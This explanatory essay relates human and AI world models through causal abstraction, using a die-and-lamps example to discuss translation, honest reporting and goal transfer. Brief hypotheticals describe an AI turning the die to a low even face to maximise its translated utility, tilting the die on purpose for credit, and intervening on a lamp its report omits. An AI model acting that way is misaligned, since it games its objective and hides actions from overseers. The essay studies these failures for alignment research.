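# Relating Human and AI World Models Through a Shared Low-Level System

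## What does it mean for two world models to describe one underlying system?

A world model is an agent's internal description of the states the world can be in, how one state leads to the next, and what would happen if someone intervened. Every world model leaves things out. For example, an engineer working with a tank of gas tracks its temperature and pressure but ignores the individual molecules.

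Two agents can leave different things out of their models of the same system without either being wrong. This matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because a capable AI system may sort the world into categories that do not match human ones. Alignment researchers call this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and categories a model uses.

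One proposal for relating two world models is to describe the world they both represent in fine detail, work out how each model simplifies that description, and then translate by going down from one model to the detailed description and up into the other. Judging this proposal requires a precise account of what makes a coarse model a correct simplification of a finer one, which the theory of causal models provides.

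### World models as causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables.

A six-sided die controls two lamps. Lamp 1 is on when the die shows 4 or more, and lamp 2 is on when it shows an even number. A causal model of this device has three variables (die, lamp 1, lamp 2) and an equation for each lamp. The factors that decide the throw lie outside the model. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) call such factors exogenous variables and express chance as a probability distribution over them.

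A state of the model assigns one value to every variable, for example (4, on, on). There are 24 combinations of values, but the equations rule out most of them, such as a 4 with lamp 1 off. Once the number is given, exactly one state satisfies both equations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes finding this state as running the model, starting from the variables that have no causes inside the model and working forward. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses Solve(M) for the state or states that satisfy all the equations of a model M.

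An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing the same value. Someone who sees that lamp 1 is on can conclude that the die shows at least 4, but connecting the lamp to a battery neither changes the die nor reveals anything about it.

A causal model also needs a list of the interventions it is meant to cover. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. If nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains, but people can take out the bulbs, the model should contain only the interventions "bulb 1 off", "bulb 2 off" and "both off".

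Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that chooses optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. This gives a theoretical reason to represent an agent's knowledge as a causal model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an AI system's beliefs this way and draws on the theorem. Real systems do not choose optimally under every shift, so the theorem supports causal models as an idealisation of what a very capable agent knows, but it does not show that any particular AI system contains one.

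### When a coarse model is right about a fine one

Suppose a human notices only whether the device's number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6), and whether lamp 1 is on. The human's model has two variables and one equation: lamp 1 is on when the number is high. An AI watching the same device tracks whether the number is odd or even, and whether lamp 2 is on. Its equation is that lamp 2 is on when the number is even.

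An abstraction map is a function that sends each low-level state to the coarse state it counts as. The human and the AI each have one.

| Die | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Human's state | AI's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | low, lamp 1 off | odd, lamp 2 off |
| 2 | off | on | low, lamp 1 off | even, lamp 2 on |
| 3 | off | off | low, lamp 1 off | odd, lamp 2 off |
| 4 | on | on | high, lamp 1 on | even, lamp 2 on |
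| 5 | on | off | high, lamp 1 on | odd, lamp 2 off |
| 6 | on | on | high, lamp 1 on | even, lamp 2 on |

Anybody can write down a function from fine states to coarse ones, so the map alone proves little. Rubenstein and colleagues supplied the test. They wanted to know when two causal models count as descriptions of the same system, and their answer was that the models must agree about the effects of interventions. They called a coarse model that passes an exact transformation of the finer one; "exact abstraction" is a plainer name for the same thing. In the version without probabilities, which comes from *Causal Abstraction*, the condition is

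$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})$$

Here $L$ is the low-level model, $H$ is the coarse one, and $L_I$ is the low-level model after an intervention $I$. The abstraction map is $\tau$, and $\omega$ sends each low-level intervention to the coarse intervention it counts as. The equation has to hold for every intervention on the list.

Beckers and Halpern explain the condition as two routes that start at the same place and must end at the same place. For example, both routes might start with setting the die to 4. The first route runs the low-level model, which gives (4, on, on), and then applies the human's abstraction map, which turns that state into "high, lamp 1 on". The second route applies the abstraction first, so setting the die to 4 counts as setting the number to high. The human's own equation then gives lamp 1 on, so this route also ends at "high, lamp 1 on".

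The AI's model passes too. Simplifying (4, on, on) with the AI's map gives "even, lamp 2 on". Setting the die to 4 counts as setting the number to even, and the AI's equation then turns lamp 2 on. Both models also pass for the other five numbers and for tampering with the lamps. For example, connecting lamp 2 to a battery counts as doing nothing in the human's model, and nothing that the human keeps track of changes.

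Rubenstein and colleagues stated their condition for probability distributions, so it also covers throws in which no one intervenes. For a fair die, the low-level model, simplified into the human's terms, gives "high, lamp 1 on" with probability one half. The human's model gives the same probability if it treats low and high as equally likely. Rubenstein and colleagues also require two things of $\omega$. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that "set the number to high" always stands for something a person could physically do. And if one low-level intervention contains another, the coarse counterpart of the larger must contain the coarse counterpart of the smaller.

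A sensible-looking model can fail the test. Suppose the human kept "low or high" but paired it with lamp 2 instead of lamp 1. Setting the die to 4 and setting it to 5 both count as "set the number to high", but lamp 2 comes on in only one of those cases, so no equation that predicts lamp 2 from "low or high" alone can match both.

The same problem has occurred in medicine, where researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results from experiments that raised it through diet. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the variable itself. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on the heart, so two diets that raise the total by the same amount can change the risk in opposite directions.

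As Geiger, Harding and Icard note, when the test succeeds, the coarse model agrees with the fine one on both factual statements and hypothetical statements about what would follow from an intervention. The human can reason about high numbers and lamp 1 without asking for the exact number.

The guarantee is only as strong as the set of interventions it covers. Beckers and Halpern show this with two unrelated models. If no interventions are allowed, each model is in one fixed state with certainty, and each abstraction map sends every state to the other model's fixed state, then each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. To exclude such cases, they tighten the definition in steps, one of which makes the abstraction map determine $\omega$ instead of leaving it a free choice. For example, to find what "set the die to 4" means for the human, we take every low-level state in which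 the die shows 4, whatever the lamps are doing, and apply the abstraction map to each. The results are "high, lamp 1 on" and "high, lamp 1 off". These are all the human states that contain "high", so the intervention counts as "set the number to high".

Both models of the die pass this stricter test, and also the strictest in the series, constructive abstraction, in which every coarse variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. In the human's model, "low or high" comes from the die, lamp 1 comes from the low-level lamp 1, and lamp 2 is dropped. In the AI's model, "odd or even" comes from the die, lamp 2 comes from the low-level lamp 2, and lamp 1 is dropped. The grouping adds information because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, exactness alone does not determine where in the low-level model a coarse variable is located. The grouping also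 shows that, in this example, the two agents divide up the values of the same variable, the die, in different ways.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find no single formalism for causal abstraction and no consensus on which related notion suits which purpose, though the same basic agreement between levels appears in every use they survey. The choice of definition makes no difference for the die, but it could in messier cases.

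### Models that cut across each other

One model refines another when its state always determines the other's. Suppose the AI kept track of the exact number on the die. A 5 would then mean "high" in the human's model, and a 2 would mean "low". The human's model would be a coarser version of the AI's, and a single function from numbers to "low" or "high" would translate between them without anyone consulting the device.

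Rubenstein and colleagues support this shortcut by proving that exact transformations can be chained. If the AI's model is exact for the device, and the human's model is exact for the AI's model, then the human's model is exact for the device. Some work on supervising AI systems assumes a case of this kind. For instance, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a linear "ontology translation" to convert the features inside a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) into the features a human uses.

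No such function exists for the AI that tracks odd and even. Its state "even" covers 2, which the human counts as low, and 4 and 6, which the human counts as high, so "even" does not determine the human's state. There is no function in the reverse direction either, because "high" covers 5 as well as 4 and 6. Two models are cross-cutting when neither refines the other. Correcting errors would not remove the mismatch, because both models are exact.

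A larger case adapts an example from Beckers and Halpern. A grid has 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and all that matters is the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Beckers and Halpern put both counts into one coarse model. If two observers each track one count instead, their models cross-cut. The counts are still related because the two halves share a quarter of the grid. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half can have any number of black pixels from 2,500 to 5,000.

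We don't yet know how far the concepts of real AI systems cut across human ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) depicts human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each with members the other lacks. It adds that even concepts in the overlap would probably turn out to differ on close inspection. This is an expectation rather than a measurement, but if it is right, one function will rarely suffice.

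### One system with two maps out of it

For cross-cutting models, the link has to run through a description finer than either. One abstraction map takes each low-level state to a state of the human's model, and another takes it to a state of the AI's model. No map connects the two models directly. Mathematicians call this arrangement a span. To get from the AI's state to the human's, one finds all the low-level states that count as the AI's present state, then applies the human's map to them.

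(The arrows may also point the other way, from both models into some third thing, such as observations that the human and the AI share. That figure is a common target, or cospan, and it is a different arrangement.)

At the bottom of the span, the low-level system is easy to confuse with a low-level description of it. The system is the device itself, including whatever goes on inside it, and a description is one fine-grained model of the device. The model with the die and two lamps is one such description. An electrician might prefer one with voltages and switches, and both would describe the same device.

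The low-level system that a human and an AI both describe is the world outside them. It is easy to mistake this system for the AI's own machinery, because much research applies causal abstraction to neural networks. In that research, as Lorenz and Tull explain, the low-level model is the network, which the researchers know completely, and the coarse model is a readable account of what the network computes. Other researchers apply causal abstraction to weather or brains, where the low-level model represents a true state of affairs that nobody can fully inspect. A human and an AI who compare their world models are in the same position as the weather researchers.

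### Why anyone wants the link

One use of a mapping between two world models is getting questions answered, as when a human asks whether a number is high and the AI has no word for "high". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies this general problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge. The goal is to get an AI to report what it knows, including about things that the people asking cannot observe. ARC identifies learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Its call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, assumes that both models reflect some underlying reality and that a way to map between them exists, but ARC says it does not know how to do the mapping.

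In recent formal work, Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the agent's model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. For this definition, they assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true environment. They list this assumption as a limitation and ask what an honest answer could be when the question is about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. The AI in front of the lamps is in that position. Its model assigns no probability to "high", so by their definition no answer to the human's question counts as honest or dishonest.

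A link between the two models could give "honest" a meaning when their variables differ, but it would not make an AI honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that, even when the variables are shared and feedback is perfect throughout training, no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

The other use is stating goals. Suppose the human wants lamp 1 on, and the AI plans in terms of odd and even. "Make the number even" is a poor instruction, since 2 is even and leaves lamp 1 off. The goal can be stated unambiguously in low-level terms, as the die showing 4, 5 or 6. *Alignment as Translation* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that human concepts should be translated into low-level structure.

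Whether the route through the low level can do these jobs depends on three questions that the definitions leave open. The first is whether the link is definite. "Even" corresponds to 2, 4 and 6, of which one is "low" and two are "high", so the link does not yet answer the human's question. The second is whether the link depends on the low-level description. The electrician's voltages might give a different translation from the die. The third is whether such a description is available at all. Both abstraction maps need one to start from, and although anybody can list the six faces of a die, nobody has a comparable list for a hospital or an economy.

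## How do the two abstraction maps link the states of the two models?

The human's abstraction map sends every state of the device to "low" or "high", and the AI's map sends the same state to "odd" or "even". Each low-level state therefore yields a pair that consists of an AI state and a human state. For example, a die that shows 5 yields (odd, high). The induced correspondence is the set of all pairs that arise in this way. If $S$ is the set of low-level states, $\tau_A$ the AI's map and $\tau_H$ the human's, the definition reads

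$$R = \{(\tau_A(s), \tau_H(s)) : s \in S\}$$

As long as nobody tampers with the lamps, six low-level states are enough, one for each number. The table shows which numbers produce which pair.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1, 3 | 5 |
| Even | 2 | 4, 6 |

The definition uses only the two maps, so the correspondence always exists, even for an AI that models only the die and a human who models only tomorrow's weather. A low-level description that covers both subjects gives pairs such as (even, rain), and every possible pair occurs because any number can come up in any weather. Neither the AI nor the human can learn anything about the other's subject from this correspondence.

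A correspondence is informative only if some pairs of states are missing from it. Suppose a second human cares only whether the die shows a six. An odd number is never a six, so the pair (odd, six) does not occur, while the other three pairs do. The AI's "odd" therefore translates to "not six", but its "even" has no definite translation. Similarly, in the pixel grid, a fully black upper half rules out any count below 2,500 on the left. When the AI tracks odd or even and the human tracks low or high, however, all four pairs occur, so learning that the AI's state is "even" rules out neither human state.

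### When the correspondence is a function

The correspondence is a function from AI states to human states if every AI state corresponds to exactly one human state. This happens exactly when the AI's model refines the human's. The proof assumes only that at least one low-level state maps to each AI state.

If the AI's model refines the human's, any two low-level states that count as the same AI state also count as the same human state. For each AI state $a$, let $f(a) = \tau_H(s)$, where $s$ is any low-level state that counts as $a$. The choice of $s$ doesn't affect $f(a)$. Every pair in $R$ therefore has the form $(a, f(a))$, so $R$ is a function.

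Suppose instead that $R$ is a function, and let $s$ and $t$ be two low-level states that both map to the AI state $a$. Then $R$ contains $(a, \tau_H(s))$ and $(a, \tau_H(t))$. Since a function pairs $a$ with only one human state, $\tau_H(s)$ and $\tau_H(t)$ are equal. The AI's state therefore always determines the human's, which is what refinement means.

The same result holds with the two models swapped. Each model of the die groups together some outcomes that the other separates, so their correspondence is not a function in either direction.

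In the philosophical debate about levels of description, Christian List's *Levels* (2019) treats a level as a partition, a division of a set of possibilities into non-overlapping groups. The AI divides the six numbers into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and the human divides them into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. One partition is at least as fine as another if every group in the second is a union of groups from the first. A function then maps each finer group to the coarser group that contains it.

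List points out that fineness only partially orders partitions, so for some pairs neither partition is finer than the other. One of his examples comes from David Lewis, who defined a subject matter as a partition of possible worlds into groups that are alike in some respect, such as demography or climate. Two worlds can have the same population but different weather, or the same weather but different populations, so neither subject is at a higher level than the other. Neither of the two models of the die is at a higher level either.

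The correspondence between the two models' states depends on both maps starting from the same low-level description. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) also considers several subjects with their own causal models of a system, but it gives up the idea of one true model and connects the subjects' models to each other directly.

### Translation probabilities

The table contains something that the correspondence leaves out, which is that "even" covers two high numbers and only one low number. To make use of this, we need a probability distribution $P$ over low-level states. The translation probability of a human state $h$ given an AI state $a$ is the share of $a$'s probability that falls on low-level states that count as $h$:

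$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{\sum_{s:\ \tau_A(s)=a,\ \tau_H(s)=h} P(s)}{\sum_{s:\ \tau_A(s)=a} P(s)}$$

With a fair die, the even numbers have a total probability of 3/6, and the numbers that are both even and high (4 and 6) have 2/6. The probability of "high" given "even" is therefore 2/3. Among the odd numbers only 5 is high, so the probability of "high" given "odd" is 1/3.

Suppose now that the die is loaded, so that 2 comes up half the time and each other number comes up one time in ten. The even numbers have a total probability of 7/10, and 4 and 6 together have 2/10, so the probability of "high" given "even" falls to 2/7. The odd numbers are still equally likely, so the probability of "high" given "odd" stays at 1/3.

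| | Fair die | Loaded die |
|---|---|---|
| High, given even | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| High, given odd | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Even, given high | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Even, given low | 1/3 | 5/7 |

The AI can now answer a person who asks whether the number is high, even though its model has no variable for that. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one. When the AI's state is "even", the honest answer would be "high" for the fair die and "low" for the loaded one. The answer for the fair die would still be wrong a third of the time, so reporting the probability itself is more informative.

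If the AI's model refines the human's, every translation probability is 0 or 1. The reverse holds only if every low-level state has some chance of occurring. For example, if someone weights the die so that 2 and 5 never come up, "even" translates to "high" with certainty, although neither map refines the other. Someone who saw only throws of this die would have no reason to suspect that the two concepts differ until somebody placed a 2 on the table.

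Translating a state into the other model and back can change it. Suppose the AI knows that the fair die shows an even number. In the human's model this becomes "high with probability 2/3", and translating that back gives "even" with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. The AI's certainty is lost because the human's two categories cannot express whether the number is even.

Neither model supplies the distribution that the link between their states depends on. The human can count how often the number is high, and the AI can count how often it is even. For the loaded die, these frequencies are 30 percent and 70 percent. They are compatible with a die that never rolls a high even number and with one whose high rolls are all even, so the probability of "high" given "even" could be anywhere from 0 to 3/7. For the fair die, both frequencies are 50 percent, and the probability could be anywhere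 from 0 to 1. Narrowing these ranges requires knowing how often the two states occur together, a fact about the device that neither model includes.

### From a relation back to an underlying model

The construction so far starts with a low-level system and ends with a relation between two models. In a series of posts, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong worked in the opposite direction, starting with a relation between two models and asking when there is an underlying model that explains it.

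Armstrong's "generalised model" consists of a set of features and a probability distribution over possible worlds, where a world is an assignment of values to the features. It is simpler than a causal model because it has no equations or interventions. A relation $r$ links two generalised models by specifying which worlds of one are compatible with which worlds of the other.

The relation has to fit the probabilities. Given any set of worlds in one model, the worlds in the other model that are compatible with at least one of them must together be at least as probable as that set. The same must hold in the other direction. If both conditions are met, there is an underlying model whose worlds are the compatible pairs, with a function to each original model that reproduces that model's probabilities exactly. The underlying model and its two functions form a span. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying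 model of an imperfect morphism*, calls the two original models "different, consistent, facets" of one underlying reality.

The underlying model for the fair die has four worlds, one for each cell of the first table. Their probabilities are 2/6 for (odd, low), 1/6 for (odd, high), 1/6 for (even, low) and 2/6 for (even, high). The model does not distinguish 1 from 3 or 4 from 6, because neither the human nor the AI does.

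Armstrong's condition is the same as the one in a finite version of Strassen's theorem from 1965, which Koperberg (2022) proves combinatorially in *Couplings and Matchings*. Two probability distributions can be combined into one distribution over permitted pairs exactly when every set of outcomes on one side is no more probable than the set of its permitted partners on the other. The condition has to hold for all sets, not just single worlds. For example, two worlds with probability 0.3 each might both have the same single partner with probability 0.5. Each passes alone, but together they need 0.6. *Generalised models*, another post in Armstrong's series, abbreviates the condition to single worlds, which is too weak if read literally.

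The theorem is weaker than the phrase "underlying reality" suggests. If every pair of worlds is compatible, the condition holds automatically, because the partners of any set of worlds include every world in the other model. The models of the die and tomorrow's weather therefore have an underlying model too. The existence of an underlying model shows that two models could both be right about one reality, but not that they describe the same part of it. Nor does it give us the low-level system itself, since the underlying model's worlds are built entirely from the two models' own categories.

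The underlying model is also not unique. A second distribution over the four pairs gives each of them 1/4, and a third gives 1/2 to (odd, low) and 1/2 to (even, high). Both match a human model in which "high" has probability 1/2 and an AI model in which "even" has probability 1/2. But the probability of "high" given "even" is 1/2 under the second distribution and 1 under the third, compared with 2/3 for the real die. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a 2022 reply by a category theorist, traces this to the use of a relation, which can only mark a pair as compatible or incompatible. It suggests replacing the relation with a distribution over pairs that reproduces each model's own probabilities. For the die, the translation probabilities can be computed from that distribution. This improves the definition but leaves open how to obtain the distribution.

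### Models that disagree about the probabilities

Real models often fail Armstrong's condition. Newtonian mechanics and relativity nearly agree at low energies but diverge elsewhere, so they cannot both be exact descriptions of one reality. *Generalised models* therefore defines a distance $L(r)$, the smallest total change to the two probability distributions that would make them fit the relation. This distance is zero exactly when an underlying model can reproduce both.

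For example, suppose the human who looks only for sixes believes that a six comes up half the time, while the AI believes that odd numbers come up 70 percent of the time. These beliefs cannot both be right, because six is not odd and the two probabilities add up to 1.2. One repair is to lower the probability of a six from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises "not six" from 0.5 to 0.7. These changes add up to 0.4, and no repair has a smaller total, so $L(r)$ is 0.4.

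Armstrong then proves that an underlying model still exists if every world that has some probability in either model has at least one such partner in the other. This model cannot match both distributions, but the error can be divided between them in any proportion. If we trust the AI completely, a six has probability 0.3. If we trust the human completely, odd numbers have probability 0.5. Splitting the error equally gives odd numbers probability 0.6 and a six 0.4. The theorem allows all of these but doesn't determine which to choose, so we need other evidence to decide whose model is more accurate.

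Armstrong proposes $L(r)$ as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is, meaning a change in an agent's world model that puts its old concepts in doubt. A low value might mean that the old and new models make similar predictions, or that they differ only in situations that rarely occur. Armstrong acknowledges that the measure does not account for how different the concepts themselves are. For example, if one agent classifies die rolls as odd or even and another as low or high, every pair of states is compatible, so $L(r)$ is zero whatever the two agents believe. $L(r)$ can detect a contradiction only where the correspondence rules out some pair of states, so two models can score as perfectly consistent because their concepts are too unrelated to contradict each other.

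### Carrying a goal across

One reason to link the two models is to give an AI goals. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's internal terms, people could not convey instructions or values to it. The two models of the die are a milder case, because a translation exists but is only probabilistic.

Suppose the human values a high number at 1 and a low number at 0. The natural way to give this utility function to the AI is to average. The value of an AI state is the average human utility of the low-level states behind it, weighted by their probabilities:

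$$U_A(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U_H(h)$$

Because the human's utilities are 1 and 0, the average is the probability of "high". With the fair die, "even" is worth 2/3 and "odd" is worth 1/3, so the AI should prefer even numbers. With the loaded die, "even" is worth 2/7 and "odd" is still worth 1/3, so it should prefer odd numbers. The preference reverses because the die behaves differently, while the human's goal and the two abstraction maps stay the same.

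Averaging is right for throws that nobody controls. If the AI bets on a fair die and can see only whether the number is odd or even, it does best for the human by betting on even throws, two thirds of which are high. No other values for "odd" and "even" would predict the human's utility more accurately on average.

The problem arises when the AI chooses the number. Suppose it can turn the die by hand, and 2 is the easiest face to reach. If it turns the die to 2, the state is "even", which the AI's utility function values at 2/3, but the human gets a low number, which is worth 0. The AI's utility function gives 2, 4 and 6 the same value, so it doesn't reflect this failure. If the AI turns the die to 2 a hundred times, its total utility is about 67 and the human's is 0.

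The probability that an even throw is high was 2/3, but the AI did not throw the die. Its choice replaced the distribution used to compute the average. The formula does not account for how a state came about, which is one reason actions need separate treatment.

A cautious alternative is to value each AI state by the worst low-level state it could correspond to. This fails for the die, because "even" could be a 2 and "odd" could be a 1 or a 3, so both states are worth 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer either. It works when the correspondence rules out the bad outcome. For example, if the human only wants to avoid a six, "odd" is always safe, and the AI needs no distribution.

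The other remedy is to state the goal at the low level, where faces 4, 5 and 6 are worth 1 and the others 0. *Model splintering formalism*, an earlier version of Armstrong's framework from 2020, calls this refactoring. Refactoring takes a reward function defined on a coarse model and gives each state of a finer model the reward of the coarse state it belongs to. It loses no information and needs no probabilities.

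The AI's abstraction map loses the information when it reduces six values to two states. An AI that plans in terms of faces can use the low-level goal directly, but one that plans in terms of odd and even would first have to learn to tell 2 from the other even numbers and 5 from the other odd ones. The correspondence shows exactly which distinctions are missing, namely those that separate two human states within a single AI state.

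### When a concept has no settled application

So far, both maps have assigned a high-level state to every low-level state, but human concepts are often less complete. Suppose the die comes to rest tilted against the rim of its tray, halfway between 2 and 4. The AI can reasonably count this as "even", since both numbers are even. The human has never decided whether such a die is low or high.

A partial function is a map that has no output for some inputs. Causal abstraction theorists differ about whether to allow such maps. Geiger and colleagues allow them "for more flexibility", and note that Beckers and Halpern require the map for each coarse variable to be defined for every input.

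If the maps can be partial, the test of whether the coarse model agrees with the fine one needs a convention for the states they leave out. Geiger and colleagues offer three. Under their main convention, the test fails whenever the low-level model produces a state that the map does not cover. The second requires only that the map send every state the low-level model produces to a predicted coarse state, so an uncovered state still makes the test fail. The third sends all uncovered states to one extra value that stands for "undefined". The first two are severe for a human's model of the world, because a single tilted die would stop "low or high" from counting as an exact abstraction, however well it worked the rest of the time.

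The induced correspondence requires a similar decision about the tilted die. One option is to ignore the die and form pairs only from the low-level states that both maps cover. The proof about refinement then still holds for those states. The other is to add a third human state, "neither", which gives the AI's "even" a third partner.

The two options give different translation probabilities. Suppose the die ends up tilted one time in ten, and the six faces are otherwise equally likely. If we ignore the tilted die, the probability of "high" given "even" is still 2/3. If we count it as "neither", the AI's "even" translates as "high" with probability 6/11, "low" with probability 3/11 and "neither" with probability 2/11.

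For goals, the second option requires a value for a tilted die, which the human's utility function does not provide. With the fair die, this value hardly matters. Whether the human gives "neither" a value of 0 or 1, "even" is worth at least 6/11 and "odd" is worth 1/3, so the AI should prefer even numbers. With the loaded die, suppose the tilted position again takes a tenth of the probability and the faces keep their proportions. Then "even" is worth about 0.25 if a tilted die is worth 0 and about 0.38 if it is worth 1, while "odd" is worth 0.33. Whether the AI should prefer odd or even therefore depends on a judgement that the human has never made.

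Ignoring the tilted die avoids the question, but the AI would still classify the tilted position as "even" and value it at the average for even faces. An AI that tilted the die on purpose would therefore get full credit for a state the human has no view about.

*Model splintering formalism* allows for such gaps from the start by letting a feature have no value or several. "The height of white light" has no value, for instance, and "the frequency of white light" has many. In the post, a reward function splinters when a finer model contains new situations and there is no single natural way to extend the reward to them. For example, a model that treats happiness and smiling as one thing works until one occurs without the other, and then it has no rule for choosing between them. The post also gives an easy case, a reward based on momentum, which carries over to any finer model in which momentum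 still makes sense. The tilted die is harder because calling it low and calling it high are equally natural.

The gap is larger if the AI has a state for the tilted die, separate from "odd" and "even", and no human state corresponds to it. Armstrong's theorem about imperfect links does not apply either, because it requires every world with nonzero probability to have a possible partner in the other model. If the AI reported this state, no translation probability could express the report in the human's terms, so the human would have to learn a new concept to understand it.

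## Does the link carry over to actions and their effects?

The translation probabilities describe throws that nobody controls. A human who instructs an AI, or asks what an action would cause, also needs a link between interventions and needs to know how wrong a translated prediction can be.

### Which interventions correspond

Every low-level intervention counts as one intervention in the human's model and one in the AI's. For example, setting the die to 5 counts as "set the number to high" for the human and as "set the number to odd" for the AI. The set of all such pairs is a correspondence between interventions. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the list of low-level interventions, and $\omega_A$ and $\omega_H$ send each one to the AI's and the human's version of it, the definition reads

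$$R_{\mathrm{int}} = \{(\omega_A(I), \omega_H(I)) : I \in \mathcal{I}\}$$

| Low-level intervention | In the AI's model | In the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Set the die to 1 or 3 | set to odd | set to low |
| Set the die to 2 | set to even | set to low |
| Set the die to 4 or 6 | set to even | set to high |
| Set the die to 5 | set to odd | set to high |
| Connect lamp 1 to a battery | do nothing | turn lamp 1 on |
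| Connect lamp 2 to a battery | turn lamp 2 on | do nothing |

A person can carry out "make it high" by setting the die to 4, 5 or 6. In the AI's model, setting it to 4 or 6 is "set to even" and setting it to 5 is "set to odd", so the instruction doesn't correspond to a single intervention in that model.

Several candidate interventions can all work. An AI that tracked the exact number would have three to choose from, and each would produce a high number. The AI that tracks odd and even has two, and neither guarantees a high number, because "set to even" also covers 2 and "set to odd" also covers 1 and 3. Suppose each intervention is equally likely to produce any of its three faces. The AI's best choice is then "set to even", which gives a high number two times in three. If it instead chooses "even" two times in three and "odd" one time in three, matching the proportions among the high numbers,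 it succeeds only 5/9 of the time.

When the AI's model refines the human's, each AI-level intervention corresponds to at most one human-level intervention. This relies on the stricter definition from Beckers and Halpern, in which the abstraction map determines which high-level intervention, if any, each low-level intervention corresponds to. An AI-level intervention restricts which AI states are possible. Since each AI state determines the human's state, the remaining AI states determine which human states are possible, and these identify the human-level intervention.

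The lamp example shows a different kind of gap, because the AI's model does not include lamp 1. If the AI connected that lamp to a battery and listed its interventions in its own terms, the list would leave out the battery and still be correct by the AI's model. A human who cares about lamp 1 could not tell from the list whether the AI had intervened on it.

### When an abstraction merges interventions that differ

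The human's model treats setting the die to 4, 5 or 6 as one intervention, which is safe because lamp 1 comes on in all three cases. In general, an abstraction can safely merge two interventions only if they have the same effects on everything the coarse model tracks. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. It follows from the exactness test because a single prediction for the merged intervention cannot match two different outcomes. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also uses this test to define a faithful abstraction.

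Each model of the die satisfies the condition on its own, but a question that combines the two may not. Suppose the human asks what lamp 1 will do if the AI sets the die to an even number. The cause comes from the AI's model and the effect from the human's. Setting the die to 2 leaves lamp 1 off, while setting it to 4 or 6 turns it on, so the AI's model groups together interventions that differ in an effect the human cares about.

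*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical cholesterol example. Total cholesterol is low if HDL and LDL are both low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are high. HDL is high in 20 percent of people, and LDL is independently high in 40 percent.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
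| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

In this population the overall risk is about 48 percent. A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium might raise HDL and lower LDL, which cuts the risk to 10 percent, or lower HDL and raise LDL, which increases it to 80 percent. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because setting total cholesterol does not determine the values of its underlying causes.

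There are at least four ways to answer the question of what setting total cholesterol to medium does to the risk. One can give the whole range of results, put a prior probability on each combination of HDL and LDL, or say that the information does not settle the question. The fourth way, reporting just one of the possible results as the effect, is misleading. A randomised trial of a single drug gives this fourth kind of answer, because it measures the effect of that drug's particular way of changing HDL and LDL. Its data cannot show whether another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite.

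Ambiguity depends on the effect as well as the cause. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10 percent for low total cholesterol, 30 percent for medium and 80 percent for high, regardless of the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that HDL alone causes is still ambiguous.

People who cannot measure HDL and LDL can sometimes still tell the two versions apart. Suppose that HDL causes one disease and LDL another, and that researchers record both. In the first version, unlike the second, these diseases help predict heart disease even when total cholesterol is known, which shows that total cholesterol leaves out relevant information. Among people with medium total cholesterol, the numbers that Spirtes and Scheines chose imply a heart disease rate of about 36 percent for those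 with the HDL-related disease and 77 percent for those without it.

The same check works between two agents. If the number is sometimes high and sometimes low while the AI's state stays "even", the AI's category merges cases that the human distinguishes. The check finds only differences that occur in the data, so it would not help with the die weighted never to show 2 or 5.

### Giving an ambiguous intervention a meaning

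Xia and Bareinboim ask what can be recovered when the condition fails. In their example, insurance claims succeed 90 percent of the time under plans 1 and 3 and 10 percent of the time under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, but a data scientist records only "cheap" or "expensive". Giving a customer a cheap plan then has no single effect, because the chance of a successful claim depends on which cheap plan the customer gets.

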